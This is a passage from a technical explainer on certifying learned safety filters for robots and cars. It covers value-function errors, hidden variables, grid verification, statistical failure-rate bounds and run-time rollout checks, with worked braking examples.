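A bounded horizon removes the need for a discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) learns the undiscounted value over such a horizon. The result certifies safety only up to the horizon, unless the system has by then reached a state where it can stay safe. The car can stop from speeds of up to 10 m/s within 2 seconds, but a walking robot's motion may have no such natural endpoint.

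### Time steps, unfamiliar states and hidden variables

The theorem for the Q-CBF filter covers only the sampled states. The margins for sampled control discussed earlier need bounds on the dynamics, which a designer without a model may not have. If the simulator uses finer time steps than the controller, the designer can record the smallest safety margin within each control step. El-Hajj and colleagues do this in their training targets, with ten 0.01-second simulation steps in each 0.1-second control step. This shortens the time between checked states but cannot exclude a brief failure between two simulation steps.

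The error bound ε must also hold in every state the filter will encounter. Training only reduces the average error on recorded transitions, and a new task policy may take the system to states outside that data. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh and colleagues trained the racing critic at 26 °C in ideal weather, with no wind or tyre wear. They specify these conditions as part of the operational design domain, the conditions under which the filter is supposed to work. The study therefore provides no evidence about worn tyres or a wet track.

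If such a condition varies but is not an input to the critic, the same input can correspond to several states. Suppose the car's brakes can decelerate it at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 2.5 m/s² on a wet one. At a distance of 15 m and a speed of 10 m/s, V is 5 m when the road is dry and −5 m when it is wet. If a fifth of the training data comes from wet roads and the critic's only inputs are distance and speed, least squares pulls its output towards the average, about 3 m. The filter would then treat the car on the wet road as safe, even though it cannot stop in time.

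The racing critic's measurements from earlier time steps reduce this problem, but they span only a tenth of a second. They can show how the tyres respond to a manoeuvre in progress, but perhaps not how well the car will brake before the driver has touched the pedal. The designer could treat the unknown road surface as a disturbance and assume the worst case, but at 15 metres and 10 m/s the filter would then classify even a car on a dry road as unable to stay safe.

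With disturbances, the guarantee also depends on finding the worst one. The robust filter of Oh and colleagues evaluates Q only for the disturbance that a trained policy proposes. They prove that if this policy is locally optimal, any action the filter permits is also safe under every disturbance policy with similar network parameters. The proof assumes exact V and Q, and it does not cover disturbances of an entirely different kind. Suppose the worst push from the left gives a Q of 0.3 and the worst push from the right gives −0.2. A policy that always pushes from the left can be locally optimal, and the filter would then permit the action even though a push from the right could make the robot fall.

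### Proving safety from a model

A designer who has a model can try to prove that the learned functions form a valid filter. The proof does not need a bound on ε. It is enough to show two things for every state with V̂(x) ≥ 0:

- the margin ℓ(x) is nonnegative, and
- every allowed action with Q̂(x,u) ≥ γV̂(x) leads to a state with V̂(F(x,u)) ≥ 0.

The filter then always has a solution and keeps the state in the set where V̂ is nonnegative, even if V̂ differs greatly from V. This set may be smaller than the largest safe set. He and colleagues use essentially these conditions to define a state-action control barrier function.

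The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so testing individual points alone is not enough. A verification program can divide the states and actions into small boxes and compute guaranteed bounds on the network's output in each. It can also test a grid of points and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the space between them. If a condition holds at a point with a margin of 0.05 and the tested quantity changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the condition also holds at every point within 0.01.

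For the car, a grid with a spacing of 0.02 over 20 metres of distance, 10 m/s of speed and 10 m/s² of acceleration has about 250 million points. The simulated quadruped has 36 state variables and 12 inputs, so a grid with only two values of each would have about 280 trillion points. Dividing only the difficult regions into small boxes can save much of this work, but the number of boxes may still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

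The second condition contains F, so this kind of proof requires the model that the Q-CBF filter avoids at run time. Even if a black-box simulator can evaluate F at each grid point, the designer still needs a bound on how much F can change between points. He et al. object that such bounds are hard to estimate for a neural network, and they doubt that useful ones can be obtained for unknown dynamics. A proof about a simulator applies to the real machine only if the designer knows how much the two can differ.

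### Bounds from random tests

Statistical tests of the filter do not require the equations of the dynamics. If the filter's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes N independent trials without a failure is (1−p)^N. After N such trials, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is the largest p for which this probability is at least 5%. For 50 trials, the bound is 5.8%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 with one failure.

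The bound holds only if the trials are random draws from the conditions in which the filter will operate and the designer does not change the filter after seeing the results. Even then, it applies to only one trial. At a failure rate of 0.1% per drive, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 drives is 63%. Random trials also provide little information about the worst disturbance unless they include it.

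The same kind of sampling can correct the threshold of a learned value V̂. The designer draws random starting states, simulates the fallback policy from each, and sets δ to the highest V̂ among the starts that ended in failure. With 2,995 starts, the designer can be 95% confident that a new random start has at most a 0.1% chance of having a V̂ above δ and still failing. If only a tenth of all starts have a V̂ above δ, up to 1% of those may fail.

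For the discounted critic with ρ = 0.992 and speeds up to 10 m/s, δ would be at most 0.55 m, less than the 2.97 m from the general bound. If starting speeds go up to 20 m/s, δ can rise to about 4.1 m. The filter would then reject many slow cars that are safe, because a single threshold has to cover the worst error at any speed.

Choosing a threshold from random samples in this way is called scenario optimisation. Conformal prediction uses the same ordering of samples to bound the next observation. For each of 999 simulated runs, the designer computes an error, which is the amount by which V̂ at the start exceeded the smallest margin that occurred during the run. The next run's error has a probability of at most 0.1% of exceeding the largest of these, provided that the run comes from the same conditions. This probability is an average over possible sets of 999 runs, which is why fewer than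 2,995 runs are needed. Oh and colleagues suggest conformal prediction as a check on their critic and cite Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2024).

A bound for random starting states does not automatically apply to the states the system reaches under the filter. The task policy may repeatedly push the system towards the edge of the safe set, where V̂ is most likely to have the wrong sign. Adding up the risks of individual steps does not help much, since 1,000 steps with a risk of 0.1% each give a total bound of 100%. Testing complete runs with the filter and the task policy together is better, but a new task policy requires new tests.

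He et al. used sampling to check the conditions of their input-to-state result. The function they learned for their vehicle from a safe controller satisfied the conditions with ε = 0.083 at all training samples. With their decay factor of 0.1, this requires moving the constraint by about 0.18, and they had moved it by 0.2. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, they conclude with high confidence that the conditions hold throughout the continuous sets.

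This conclusion is too strong. The inequality bounds the share of points that violate the conditions but does not rule out violations. It also requires independent samples that were not used to choose the function, but the network was fitted to these samples, and many came from the same trajectories. With fresh samples and no violations among them, bounding the share at 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million points using Hoeffding's inequality and 2,995 using the exact calculation.

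### Simulating the consequences before acting

A filter can also check a proposed action at run time by simulating one step with that action, followed by the fallback policy until the system reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill in front of the wall. If the simulation contains no failure, the filter applies the action and stores the fallback manoeuvre. Otherwise, it continues with the manoeuvre stored at the previous step.

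This restores the guarantee for all future steps if the simulation is exact and the system starts with a verified manoeuvre, because the filter then always has a complete plan that ends safely. The guarantee holds even if the critic is wrong, since the critic only supplies the fallback policy and perhaps the candidate actions. A poor critic makes the filter reject too many actions, but it cannot make it accept an unsafe one.

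Suppose the car is 10.7 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and the task policy wants to coast. A Q-CBF filter with γ = 0 and the discounted critic accepts this action because the next state has a discounted value of +0.25 m. A filter that simulates one coasting step followed by full braking rejects it because the simulated car stops 30 centimetres past the wall. With full braking from the start, the car stops 70 centimetres before the wall.

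Hsu and colleagues (2021) treat the learned policy as an untrusted oracle. A supervisor predicts the policy's consequences, and they report that this retains the guarantee of zero violations. Oh and colleagues propose a similar check for their robust filter, using a simulator that runs faster than real time. The simulator can be a black box, so the designer needs neither derivatives nor control-affine dynamics, but the filter again needs the next-state map F at run time.

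The coasting check also needs enough computing time. It covers 2.1 seconds of motion, and the filter has less than 0.1 seconds to run it, so the simulator must run more than 21 times faster than real time to check a single action. To check 2,000 candidates one by one, it would have to run more than 42,000 times faster than real time. A designer can reduce the work by letting the critic pick one action and simulating only that one.

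An inexact simulator weakens the guarantee. Suppose a car is 10.2 metres from a wall and moving at 10 m/s. If the simulated brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the real ones 4.5 m/s², the car stops 20 centimetres before the wall in the simulation but hits it in reality, because it needs 11.1 metres to stop. The designer can solve this for the car by simulating the weakest brakes they consider possible. The worst case is less obvious for a robot that someone can push at any point and in any direction. Simulating one adversarial disturbance policy only shows that the plan is safe under that policy. To cover every disturbance in the bounded set, the filter would have to compute a region that contains all possible trajectories, which again requires bounds on the dynamics.

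The simulation must also start from the real current state. The racing filter's 133 measurements do not include everything that determines the car's motion, and another driver's next move is not part of the state. A rollout therefore needs assumptions about the unmeasured variables and the opponent, and is only as reliable as those assumptions.
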